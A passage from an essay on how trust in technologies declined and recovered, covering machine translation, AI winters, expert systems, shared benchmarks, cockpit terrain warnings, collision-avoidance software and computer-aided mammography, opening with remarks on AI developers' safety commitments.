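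Developers' promises have also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop by itself when it cannot show that risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the revision as necessary flexibility. A critic can reasonably reply that a company less sure of its safeguards should make firmer commitments. Anthropic did slow some of its training in 2026, as Cotra notes, so the weaker promise did not prevent caution on that occasion.

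Some people inside the companies now expect future models to be less reliable unless research catches up. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a memo for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judged most current models to be fairly well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. Holding both views is reasonable for a developer whose next model will be harder to test than the last. Users of ordinary software have little reason to hold both, because they expect a company's product to have fewer faults as the company fixes them.

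## How did confidence in AI research return after earlier disappointments?

American funders lost confidence in machine translation in the 1960s, and companies lost confidence in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) in the late 1980s. Substantial US funding for machine translation took about twenty years to return, and attendance at AI conferences took about twenty-five years to regain its 1986 peak. By then researchers had changed both their methods and how they showed that those methods worked.

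### The demonstration that set the standard

On 7 January 1954, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM computer in New York, and the machine printed them in English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who ran the project with IBM, told reporters that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might translate important kinds of text in several languages.

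The translation program could do very little, as Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. It had 250 dictionary entries and six rules that used number codes attached to the entries. For example, Russian puts the two words of "major general" in the opposite order, so the word for "general" carried the code 21 and the word for "major" carried 110. When the program reached a 110, it checked for an earlier 21 and, if it found one, printed the two English words in reverse. The rules chose between at most two translations of a word. None of the test sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause.

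Most of the sixty or so sentences that the Georgetown team's program translated in 1954 were about organic chemistry, and a larger dictionary would have let the program translate others built the same way. About twenty sentences on other subjects impressed the journalists more, but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for them. Rival research groups were dismissive and disliked seeing research conducted through newspapers. The Georgetown team dropped the 1954 method a few months into its next project.

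Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was to attract money, which he did. Soviet researchers read about the demonstration and began their own work on translation. Their interest seems to have encouraged a US grant to Georgetown in June 1956 for a project with more than twenty researchers. The CIA provided the money through the National Science Foundation.

Sociologists who study expectations in technology argue that promises bring a field money and staff before it has results, and that funders later judge the results by the promises. Researchers who make cautious forecasts can meet them more easily, but may lose grants to rivals who promise more. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe a "pyramid system" of this kind in later research on language. Researchers promised more in each proposal than in the last, and declared the earlier problems solved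 when the money ran out. This worked while funding was plentiful and then led to a bust.

### What ALPAC measured

Ten years after the demonstration, the agencies that paid for machine translation asked for advice. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whose members included two former translation researchers. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) drew on a test of how well people understood Russian scientific documents in English. Some read human translations, while others read the output of the US Air Force's machine, either raw or after an editor had corrected it. Readers of the machine's output did worse on every measure:

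| Compared with human translation | Physics, raw | Physics, corrected | Earth sciences, raw | Earth sciences, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate by | 10% | 3% | 16% | 5% |
| Slower by | 21% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| Lower comprehension by | 29% | 13% | 25% | 23% |

Readers could learn a lot from raw machine translations, but correcting them made them expensive. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translation and $33 for translation by outside contractors. A government service that used part-time specialists charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts preferred its translations. The service promised 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document took 109 days to pass through the Air Force's system. It had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month, so the country had no shortage of translators for machines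 to relieve.

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also printed sentences from Dostert's 1954 demonstration beside recent output and noted that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program handled only sentences chosen for it, while the later ones had to translate unprepared text. But the reading tests and the costs did not depend on that comparison, and they justified a low opinion of the machines of the time.

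The committee still wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, and to pay for better ways to evaluate translations and for tools to help human translators. In a West German experiment, translators without a computer-made glossary took 66 percent longer on average than those who had one. After others feared that the report would end support for computational linguistics too, the committee's chairman, John Pierce, suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on it.

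Readers remembered the report's criticism better than its recommendations. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years and persuaded other scientists that it was hopeless. In Lee and See's terms, their distrust had low specificity, because evidence about a few systems in the 1960s lowered confidence in every later one. The report was not the only cause of the decline in funding. Georgetown had received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s.

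### Whether AI had a winter in the 1970s

Many histories call the years from about 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest declined, and blame a British report. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote it in 1973 for the UK's Science Research Council, which wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's AI laboratory in Edinburgh. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on how the brain works, but opposed ambitious attempts to unite them in a science of machine intelligence. It is unclear how much his attack on one laboratory affected funding abroad. Also in 1973, the US Congress barred ARPA, the military research agency later renamed DARPA, from funding research without a direct military use, which reduced its freedom to support AI independently of Lighthill's report.

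In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh rejects the idea of a general slump in the 1970s. He counted members of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while the whole society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership reflects interest in AI rather than funders' trust in it. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories with large military grants may have suffered. Their researchers were also the most likely to write memoirs, which could explain why the decade has a worse reputation than the membership figures suggest.

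### Why expert systems sold and then stopped selling

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh does think that a real winter followed the 1980s boom in expert systems. To build such a system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert and turned the answers into rules. The engineer then tried them on test cases, traced any mistake to the rules behind it, and asked the expert how to change them. The best-known example, XCON, worked out how the computer maker DEC should assemble each customer's order. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

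Other companies hoped for similar savings. Annual investment had reached about $1 billion by 1985, according to the usual estimates (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). Japan had started a large national computing project, and American researchers used fear of Japanese competition to argue for public money. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military uses, including self-driving vehicles.

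Customers then found two weaknesses. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. A program with rules for blood infections cannot give sensible advice about a broken leg, and may not detect that the case lies outside its subject. The systems also could not learn, so people had to rewrite the rules whenever products or facts changed. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few companies could afford this, especially as a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

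DEC may still have come out ahead. If each of those 59 people cost $100,000 a year, maintenance came to $5.9 million, far less than the savings DEC reported. A company that saved $2 million with a similar staff would have lost money. XCON was good evidence that an expert system could pay for itself at a large manufacturer, but much weaker evidence that one could do so at a bank or a hospital. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, where even a good system saved doctors little work because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

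The market failed in other ways too. Several firms sold expert systems without rules, although writing the rules was the main expense, and others sold specialized computers that cheaper general-purpose machines soon overtook. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. The four leading software firms that Senator lists no longer exist. The expert-system technique survived as a feature of databases and other business software, where it did one part of a larger job.

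### How shared tests won back funders

In the mid-1980s, Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted funding for speech and language research by making measurement central to it. Church and Hestness believe that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. According to a conference abstract published by AAAS (2011), DARPA organised most of this research around common tasks from 1987, originally as a protection against fraud. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* lists "objective performance evaluation" among the two programmes' main features.

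In a typical shared test of speech recognition, organisers give every team the same recordings to develop its system and keep others hidden. Each system then transcribes the hidden recordings, and the organisers compare the results with what the speakers said:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

If a speaker says 100 words and a system gets 6 wrong, misses 3 and adds 1, its error rate is 10 percent. An official who knows nothing about linguistics can see whether that rate falls the next year and which team has the lowest. Testing on hidden data also prevents the special preparation that made the 1954 demonstration so impressive, because teams cannot tailor dictionary entries to sentences they have not seen.

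Shared tests gave funders a reason to expect improvement without relying on researchers' promises. They also made modest results respectable. In 1988, Kenneth Church was nervous about presenting a program that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, because other researchers had already claimed to have solved much harder problems, but the audience welcomed a program that worked.

Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations, so BLEU, a measure introduced in 2002, compares a system's output with several human versions. Even a fair score can mislead sponsors. Church and Hestness describe a large gap between how well systems do on standard tests and on the tasks that sponsors care about. For example, a falling error rate on one set of recordings is good evidence that a system will do better on similar recordings, but weaker evidence that it will do better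 on a noisy telephone line.

### The move to statistics

The methods that did well on these tests came largely from outside mainstream AI. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh traces them to an IBM group that began work on speech recognition in the 1970s. The group used a computer to calculate how often one word follows another in a huge collection of text, rather than writing rules of grammar. The program can then choose "right" over the identical-sounding "write" after "turn", because "turn right" is much more common. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had digitized while defending itself in antitrust cases.

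By 1984, IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. IBM applied similar methods to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research. By the end of the 1990s, people could buy usable software for transcribing continuous speech on a home computer.

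DARPA's shared tests helped outsiders see that the statistical approach worked, in a field where reviewers had tended to favor papers from their own school of thought. IBM had begun its work on that approach before the tests started. Computers also became much cheaper in the same years. The historical record does not show how much each cause contributed, but the tests would not have restored confidence if the scores had stayed poor.

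### What changing the name achieved

In 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott imagined a collapse of AI funding after which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Much of this happened. Companies that had sold rule-based programs as "expert systems" in the 1980s sold the same basic idea under the name "business logic" in the 1990s. Researchers who trained neural networks, the approach behind today's chatbots, usually described their work as machine learning or pattern recognition. Senator lists "decision support" and "machine intelligence" among the terms people used in proposals to avoid the name AI.

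A new name can correct distrust that has spread to technologies that don't deserve it. Neural networks learned from data and had little in common with expert systems, so the failure of expert systems was weak evidence against them. The name "business logic" is harder to defend this way because it referred to hand-written rules, and customers who had learned that such rules were costly to maintain needed to know they were buying more of them. The new name was fair only if the supplier had also found a use for the rules that justified their upkeep.

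Relabelling also makes the recovery look slower than it was:

| What declined | Start of decline | Sign of recovery | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US funding for machine translation | 1966 | Mid-1980s | About 20 years |
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | Early 2010s | About 25 years |

People regained confidence in some AI methods years before they regained confidence in the term "artificial intelligence". Attendance at AI conferences reached its lowest point around 1999, when speech recognition was already on sale to the public.

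### Whether the people who build a technology doubt it most

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that confidence in a technology depends on how close people are to it. He argued that those who produce knowledge about it are aware of its weaknesses and are less certain than those who use or support it from further away. People who oppose it or favour a rival are also uncertain. He called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty dips for the confident group in the middle.

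Machine translation partly fits MacKenzie's claim. Paul Garvin, who did the linguistic work for the 1954 demonstration, later told ALPAC that he would not advise his company to offer a translation service, while several government agencies were proposing to spend more on the machines. The confident people were mostly managers and funders. People who had to read or edit the output had good reason to doubt it, so using it did not make them as certain as a simple version of the claim would predict. The expert-systems boom also gives the claim some support, because McDermott gave his warning at an AI conference while companies and governments were rushing to invest.

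Other builders were far too confident. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, campaigned for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Church and Hestness admit that in their own field's boom years, "We believed that our systems worked better than they did." Researchers who lose faith may also leave the field, as both former translation researchers on ALPAC had done, so those who remain can be more hopeful than the whole group of people who have worked closely on the technology.

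MacKenzie's claim is more plausible if it covers only present reliability. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, agreed with ALPAC that machine translation was useless without human correction, but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical. Builders may well be good judges of what fails today, but people who need money for the next project have a reason to be optimistic about it.

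### What paying users change

For its first few decades, AI produced little that people wanted to buy, and research depended on a few government funders, so one critical report could do the field great harm. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes disappointment as the main theme of AI's history up to the early 2000s, apart from the brief success of expert systems.

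AI companies now sell chatbots and coding tools to the people who use them. A programmer who pays for a tool each month can judge from her own work whether to keep it, without relying on a professor's forecast or a committee's verdict. Demand can be so strong that some programmers refused to join METR's second trial because they would sometimes have had to work without AI. A failed promise about the next model is less damaging when people already find the current one useful.

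Paying customers do not guarantee lasting demand, because expert systems had them too. Many of those customers bought tools hoping to build something useful, then found they could not maintain it. Senator reports that 78 percent of organisations used AI for at least one function, but also cites an MIT project's finding that 95 percent of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. Both figures predate the models of 2026. A subscription that a company renews after a year of use is stronger evidence of lasting demand than a trial it pays for out of curiosity.

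Sales also protect investors less than they protect the technology. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, by the estimate Senator cites, compared with about $1 billion a year at the height of the expert-systems boom. A company that borrows so much that it needs ten times its present sales to repay its debt could go bankrupt if sales grew only fivefold, even with more people than ever using its product.

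## How did aircraft warnings and breast-screening software regain trust?

In the 1970s, pilots came to doubt a new alarm meant to warn them that they were about to hit the ground. Thirty years later, American radiologists were dismissing nearly all the marks that software put on breast X-rays. Engineers fixed the aircraft alarm while airlines kept using it. The early breast-screening software never showed a clear benefit in ordinary American practice, and trust recovered with a different technology.

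### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of safe cases, and that danger is present once in 10,000 cases. A million cases then include 100 dangers, of which the detector catches 95. They also include 999,900 safe cases, which produce 9,999 false alarms:

share of alerts that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

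This is about 1 alert in 106. Designers can hardly improve the figure by catching more dangers, because the false alarms come from the huge number of safe cases:

| Dangers caught | False alarms in safe cases | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 106 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making a detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more dangers. To reduce both errors, they have to give the detector better information.

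The same detector is very dependable when it gives no alert. This happens in 989,906 of the million cases, and only 5 of those are dangerous, or about 1 in 198,000. Acting on an alert and relying on the absence of one are therefore separate habits, weakened by different failures. False alarms give people a reason to doubt the next alert, and missed dangers give them a reason to keep looking when there is none.

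As with the bookkeeper's checks, the right response depends on what a mistake would cost. If a needless climb costs an airline $2,000 and a crash costs $200 million, a pilot should climb whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 100,000. An alarm that is right once in 106 times is far above that threshold, so the pilot should climb even though the warning is probably false.

### Why pilots hesitated

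On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. Accidents like this, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water without realising the danger, are called controlled flight into terrain. Studies had already found that a ground-proximity warning system could have prevented many of them, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (1998). After the TWA crash, the FAA required the system on all large turbine-powered airliners.

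The early system measured an aircraft's height above the ground directly below. It could detect that the ground was getting closer but not what lay ahead, so a safe approach over rising ground could set it off. Unwanted warnings reached 1 in every 10 approaches, according to *Safety Recommendations A-81-19 and -20* (1981) from the NTSB, the agency that investigates American air accidents. Some training exercises also set off the alarm, which damaged its credibility further.

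Pilots responded by checking their instruments or looking out of the window before doing anything else. The NTSB drew on a Boeing paper, "The Delayed Response Syndrome", which put the normal response time to a critical warning at 1 to 4 seconds. Flight recordings showed that pilots took at least 5 seconds to respond to a "pull up" warning, and sometimes 15 or more.

Two crashes suggested that delays in responding to warnings could be deadly. In May 1978, a Boeing 727 descended into the water near Pensacola, Florida, after the warning had sounded for nine seconds and the flight engineer had switched it off. In April 1980, another 727 hit a ridge on Tenerife five seconds after its warning began. The NTSB concluded that a prompt response would have saved the first aircraft, and that the second could have cleared the ridge if it had immediately climbed steeply.

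Distrust explains these crashes only in part. The engineer at Pensacola wrongly thought he had been ordered to turn the system off. On Tenerife the pilot applied full power and changed the direction of his turn, but he didn't climb. Boeing's second explanation for slow responses was that most warnings came while a controller was guiding the aircraft by radar. A pilot in that position has good reason to think he is safe, even if his alarm has never been wrong.

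### What changed by 1981

Aircraft warning manufacturers first reduced the false alarms. In 1981, about six years after the rule, the NTSB wrote that design improvements had "virtually eliminated nuisance warnings". It still worried that pilots might keep doubting the warnings even after the false alarms were fixed, so it asked the FAA for two more changes.

One change was to airlines' written procedures for ground-proximity warnings. Of 12 airlines the NTSB examined, 8 told crews to pull up immediately, and only 5 of those explained how. The NTSB wanted every airline to require maximum thrust and the steepest possible climb, unless the crew could instantly see that the ground was not close. The other change was to include these warnings in simulator training and assess how crews responded. Neither change depended on persuading pilots that the alarm was reliable, because pilots who have practised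 an immediate climb can carry it out even if they suspect a false alarm.

The alarm had been saving aircraft even while pilots complained about it. In *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, Porter and Loomis (1981) searched about 23,000 safety reports, filed mostly by pilots and controllers, and found 258 about the danger of hitting the ground or an obstacle. In 18 serious incidents, the cockpit alarm or a similar warning on controllers' radar gave the first alert. In six of these, it seems to have been the only warning, and without it a crash would have been very likely. Another 29 reports were complaints about alarms that were false or seemed unnecessary. Reporting was voluntary, so the numbers don't measure how often either kind of event happened.

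Many pilots told researchers that they disliked spoken cockpit warnings, and gave the ground-proximity system as their example. When the researchers asked about voices with an extremely low false-alarm rate, many of the same pilots said these could be very useful for urgent warnings. They objected to the false-alarm rate, which engineers could change.

### What terrain maps added

The next version, which appeared in 1996, had the better information that the arithmetic shows is needed. Honeywell Aerospace, its maker, says engineers added satellite positioning and a worldwide terrain map so that the system could compare the ground ahead with the aircraft's projected path. It could then warn crews well before the danger was immediate. A former British approval official, writing for the International Federation of Airworthiness, says it could also recognise approaches that had confused the older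 system. The official calls false alerts "the enemy of any aircraft system". Don Bateman, the engineer behind the original, also developed the new version.

The FAA wanted outside evidence before it made airlines pay for the upgrade, so it commissioned two studies from a government research centre. According to *TAWS* (2006), a report to an aviation safety group, the studies found that the new system could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of the accidents analysed. Such studies can show that a warning would have come in time, but their results depend on the assumption that the crew would have obeyed it. In March 2000, the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) required the new equipment on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats.

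Aviation Today's *Terrain Avoidance Technology* (2006) reports that these accidents had dropped "to virtually zero" among American aircraft by the time those aircraft had complied. The comparison has no control group, and such accidents had already become less common after 1974, when crews had only the older alarm and controllers were also getting warnings. But the drop to near zero was the result that mattered most to pilots and regulators, and it came about thirty years after the first rule.

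False and nuisance warnings still outnumbered genuine ones seven to one in British data from April 2005 to March 2006, according to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*. The British regulator feared that crews would again be slow to react.

How often crews heard any warning had changed far more. Bateman told FlightGlobal that Honeywell's records of 500,000 flights suggested up to 60 warnings per million departures. At the worst rate the NTSB gave for the 1970s, crews would have heard 100,000 unwanted warnings per million approaches. At these rates, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year would have had about 50 unwanted warnings a year from the old system, and would get one warning of any kind in about 33 years from the new one. The two figures come from different counts, but no plausible difference in method could explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.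 A pilot who hears one warning in a career has little opportunity to learn to ignore it, even if that warning is probably false.

Recorded responses are consistent with this. In an analysis described by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots most often responded to the newer system's alerts after two seconds, within Boeing's normal range. But the recordings stop ten seconds after each alert, so they would miss the slowest responses, which had alarmed Boeing. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, found that crews had failed to respond adequately in 47 percent of the 51 accidents and incidents it examined. That figure overstates how often crews respond inadequately, because a crew that climbs at once is less likely to have an accident and be included in the sample. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System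 (EGPWS)* (2019) gave airlines guidance on measuring their own crews' responses.

Airlines caused some of the remaining false alarms. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that many had not updated the terrain and airport data since installing the system, although updates also improved the rules that trigger an alert. A pilot at one of these airlines might blame the technology for a fault that its maker had already fixed. This was hard to discover because the airlines' flight records did not include each aircraft's software version.

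### Revisions to collision-avoidance software

Collision-avoidance systems went through a similar series of repairs. They exchange signals with nearby aircraft and, if two are on course to collide, instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The calculation assumes that both will obey. In a survey published in 1993, around the time the systems became compulsory on large American airliners, pilots said they had deliberately not followed the instructions in 24.7 percent of cases.

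Engineers revised the software several times. An update in the early 1990s reduced unnecessary alerts, especially near the ground. Version 7.0, from the late 1990s, removed many alerts about aircraft that would have passed at a safe distance to one side. It also allowed the system to reverse its instructions to both aircraft if one crew did not comply.

In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany and 71 people died. One crew followed a controller's order to descend despite an instruction to climb from its collision-avoidance system. The other crew followed its own system's instruction to descend. International rules afterwards made clear that crews must follow the system when it conflicts with a controller. Version 7.1 of the system, whose standard appeared in 2008, could reverse its instructions more reliably. It also replaced the spoken command "adjust vertical speed",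 which some crews had followed in the wrong direction, with "level off".

These revisions addressed different reasons pilots failed to comply. Fewer false alerts gave pilots more reason to believe an instruction, and a clear rule established whom to obey. Plainer wording helped crews who meant to obey but misunderstood the command, a problem that better reliability alone would not have fixed.

### Whether false alarms always lead people to ignore true ones

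People who get repeated false alarms may stop responding to them, which is often called the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it among American air traffic controllers, whose screens alert them when two aircraft may come too close. They analysed 495 alerts, of which 45 percent were false. The share of false alerts ranged from 28 to 58 percent between control centres, so the researchers could check whether controllers who saw more of them behaved differently.

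Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as skilled controllers should when an alert is false. There was no evidence that they left true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

The controllers could see on radar the aircraft that had caused an alert, while a 1970s pilot flying in cloud couldn't see the hill that had set off the alarm. About half of the controllers' alerts were also true, a far higher share than for the early cockpit alarm. The study therefore suggests that people can tolerate many false alarms when they can check each one independently. It is weaker evidence about people who can't, or whose alarms are almost all false.

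### How computer-aided detection spread

Radiologists check mammograms, which are breast X-rays, for masses and for small bright specks called calcifications. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marked places that a radiologist might have missed. According to *Expanding Horizons* (Retson and Eghtedari, 2023), one part of the program looked for clusters of at least three bright spots, and another looked for larger objects with lines radiating from the centre. Its makers had trained it on only several hundred cases.

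Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) software for less than 5 percent of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, increased what it paid for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used the software for 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

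The early evidence came largely from sets of images in which cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening. Suppose a program marks 90 percent of cancers and also puts two false marks on every woman's mammogram. In a test set of 100 women, half of whom have cancer, it makes 45 true marks and 200 false ones, so 1 mark in 5 or 6 is right. Among 10,000 women at a screening clinic, of whom 50 have cancer, it makes 45 true marks and 20,000 false ones, so only about 1 mark in 445 is right. A radiologist who tried the program in the laboratory would therefore think much better of it than one who used it every day.

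### What the studies found

In 2007, a team led by the physician Joshua Fenton published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the share of healthy women who correctly got a negative result fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent after adoption, and biopsies rose by about 20 percent. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The researchers estimated that for each extra cancer found, radiologists would have to call back 157 more women and take biopsies from 15 of them.

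Only 156 women screened with CAD in that study had cancer, too few to rule out a real improvement in detection. The software was also new to the radiologists. Fenton's team then analyzed 1.6 million mammograms in seven states, as Yee (2011) reported in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*. They again found more false positives with CAD, and no clear gain in detecting invasive cancer.

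Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009:

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result, so inexperience could not explain it. CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth that may never become invasive. The researchers adjusted for women's age, breast density and other known risks because clinics might have used the software for harder cases, which would make it look worse than it was.

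Older CAD did better as a substitute for a second reader. In Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram, a trial of 31,057 women compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 2008). The single readers found about as many cancers but called back slightly more women. CAD might therefore have saved a second reader's time in Britain, even though it did not make single readers more accurate in America.

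### Why radiologists dismissed the marks and kept the software

Radiologists soon stopped taking most of the software's marks seriously. In one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites, they rejected 97.4 percent of them. This distrust was close to warranted. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic view, computer-aided detection (CAD) would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Pilots lose little by climbing after every alarm, but a radiologist who called women back for every mark would call back almost everyone.

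The absence of a mark may have done more harm than the marks themselves. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible growth abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. They also found that the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD detected 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it. This is a subgroup result, and the researchers advise caution about it. If it is right, some radiologists distrusted the marks but still relied on their absence. The Food and Drug Administration had tried to prevent this by requiring radiologists to read each digital mammogram before looking at the marks.

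American clinics kept using CAD even though enthusiasm for it had declined and researchers expected clinics to give it up after several negative studies. In telephone surveys, 91.4 percent of facilities with digital equipment used it in 2008, 90.2 percent in 2011 and 92.3 percent in 2016, according to *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2017).

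Payment is the most likely reason clinics kept using computer-aided detection (CAD). Medicare paid about $7 per examination for it, and many private insurers paid over $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total at more than $400 million a year. Clinics would have lost this income if they had dropped the software, but their radiologists were free to ignore its marks, so the use of CAD was very weak evidence that anyone trusted it.

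### What the Swedish trial tested

The software that later changed the evidence differs from CAD mainly in how it learns. According to Retson and Eghtedari, older software relied largely on hand-written rules, while newer programs learn from thousands or tens of thousands of images, though the first CAD product also used an early form of machine learning.

A Swedish trial then tested the newer kind of software in ordinary screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI or by two radiologists without it. The program, Transpara, rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist read those rated low or intermediate and two read those rated high, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The program also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

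Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reading, reported the full results. The cancers found at screening in the table below follow from the other published figures:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |
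| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found more cancers with less work, and gave about as many false alarms as radiologists without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. These percentages cannot be compared with the American ones for CAD, because Swedish radiologists call back far fewer women and the Swedish researchers counted missed cancers over a longer period.

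The gain in sensitivity is easy to overrate. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found at screening or before the next one. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but cancers found between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Even at the most favorable end of the margin of error, they fell by about 0.6. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared after the next screening or never caused harm. Finding the ones that would have appeared later may still save lives, but the trial has not shown that it does.

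The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent in cancers diagnosed between screenings, and the results ruled out an increase of more than 18 percent. For a programme short of radiologists, equal safety with less reading for them to do is already a good reason to adopt the software.

### What the recoveries have in common

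Fewer false alarms were central to restoring pilots' trust in cockpit warnings. The comparison is less direct in breast screening, because nobody has tested Transpara against old CAD with the same radiologists and patients. The Swedish radiologists called back few healthy women with or without AI. But the new software's ratings, unlike CAD's marks, determined how many people would read each mammogram. Radiologists could rely on the software's safe ratings to save time on many cases.

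Independent evidence mattered in both fields, though only breast screening had a randomised trial. Aviation regulators could hardly have assigned some airliners to fly without a terrain alarm, so they relied on accident investigations, flight recordings and studies of past crashes. This was weaker evidence about cause and effect, but it was plentiful and continued to accumulate. Engineers learned something specific from each crash or near miss about when the alarm had failed or the crew had hesitated.

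Rules and payments kept both early systems in use after people had begun to doubt them. The FAA's mandate gave engineers time to fix the cockpit alarm, and may have stopped airlines from removing a device that was already saving aircraft. Medicare's payments kept CAD in clinics for well over a decade without a comparable improvement. Investigators examined the cockpit alarm's failures in public and its maker acted on them, whereas clinics received the same fee for CAD whether or not it found any cancers. Requiring or subsidising a system seems to help only when someone measures its failures and has a reason to fix them.

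Bateman's second system kept the purpose and the "pull up" warning of his first, so pilots could see it as the old alarm with its main fault removed. Crews responded faster in the recordings, which suggests that they changed their behaviour. CAD did not recover in this way. Other companies replaced it with software they called AI, and the Swedish trial measured how well radiologists worked with that software, but not how much they trusted it.

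A radiologist's years of dismissing CAD's marks are weak evidence against Transpara, which learned from far more images and has passed a large trial. That trial is equally weak evidence for another company's AI, which may have learned from different images and may make different mistakes. A hospital that buys an untested program because a different AI did well in the Swedish trial would repeat what American clinics did when they adopted CAD after promising laboratory results.

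## When has trust stayed low, or stayed high when it should have fallen?

Pilots responded faster to the ground alarm after engineers improved it, but a better record doesn't always make people trust a system more. Most American drivers are still afraid to ride in a self-driving car, although cars run by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The British Post Office, by contrast, mistakenly trusted an accounting system called Horizon for well over a decade while the people who ran its branches complained that the figures were wrong.

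### The Uber and Cruise crashes

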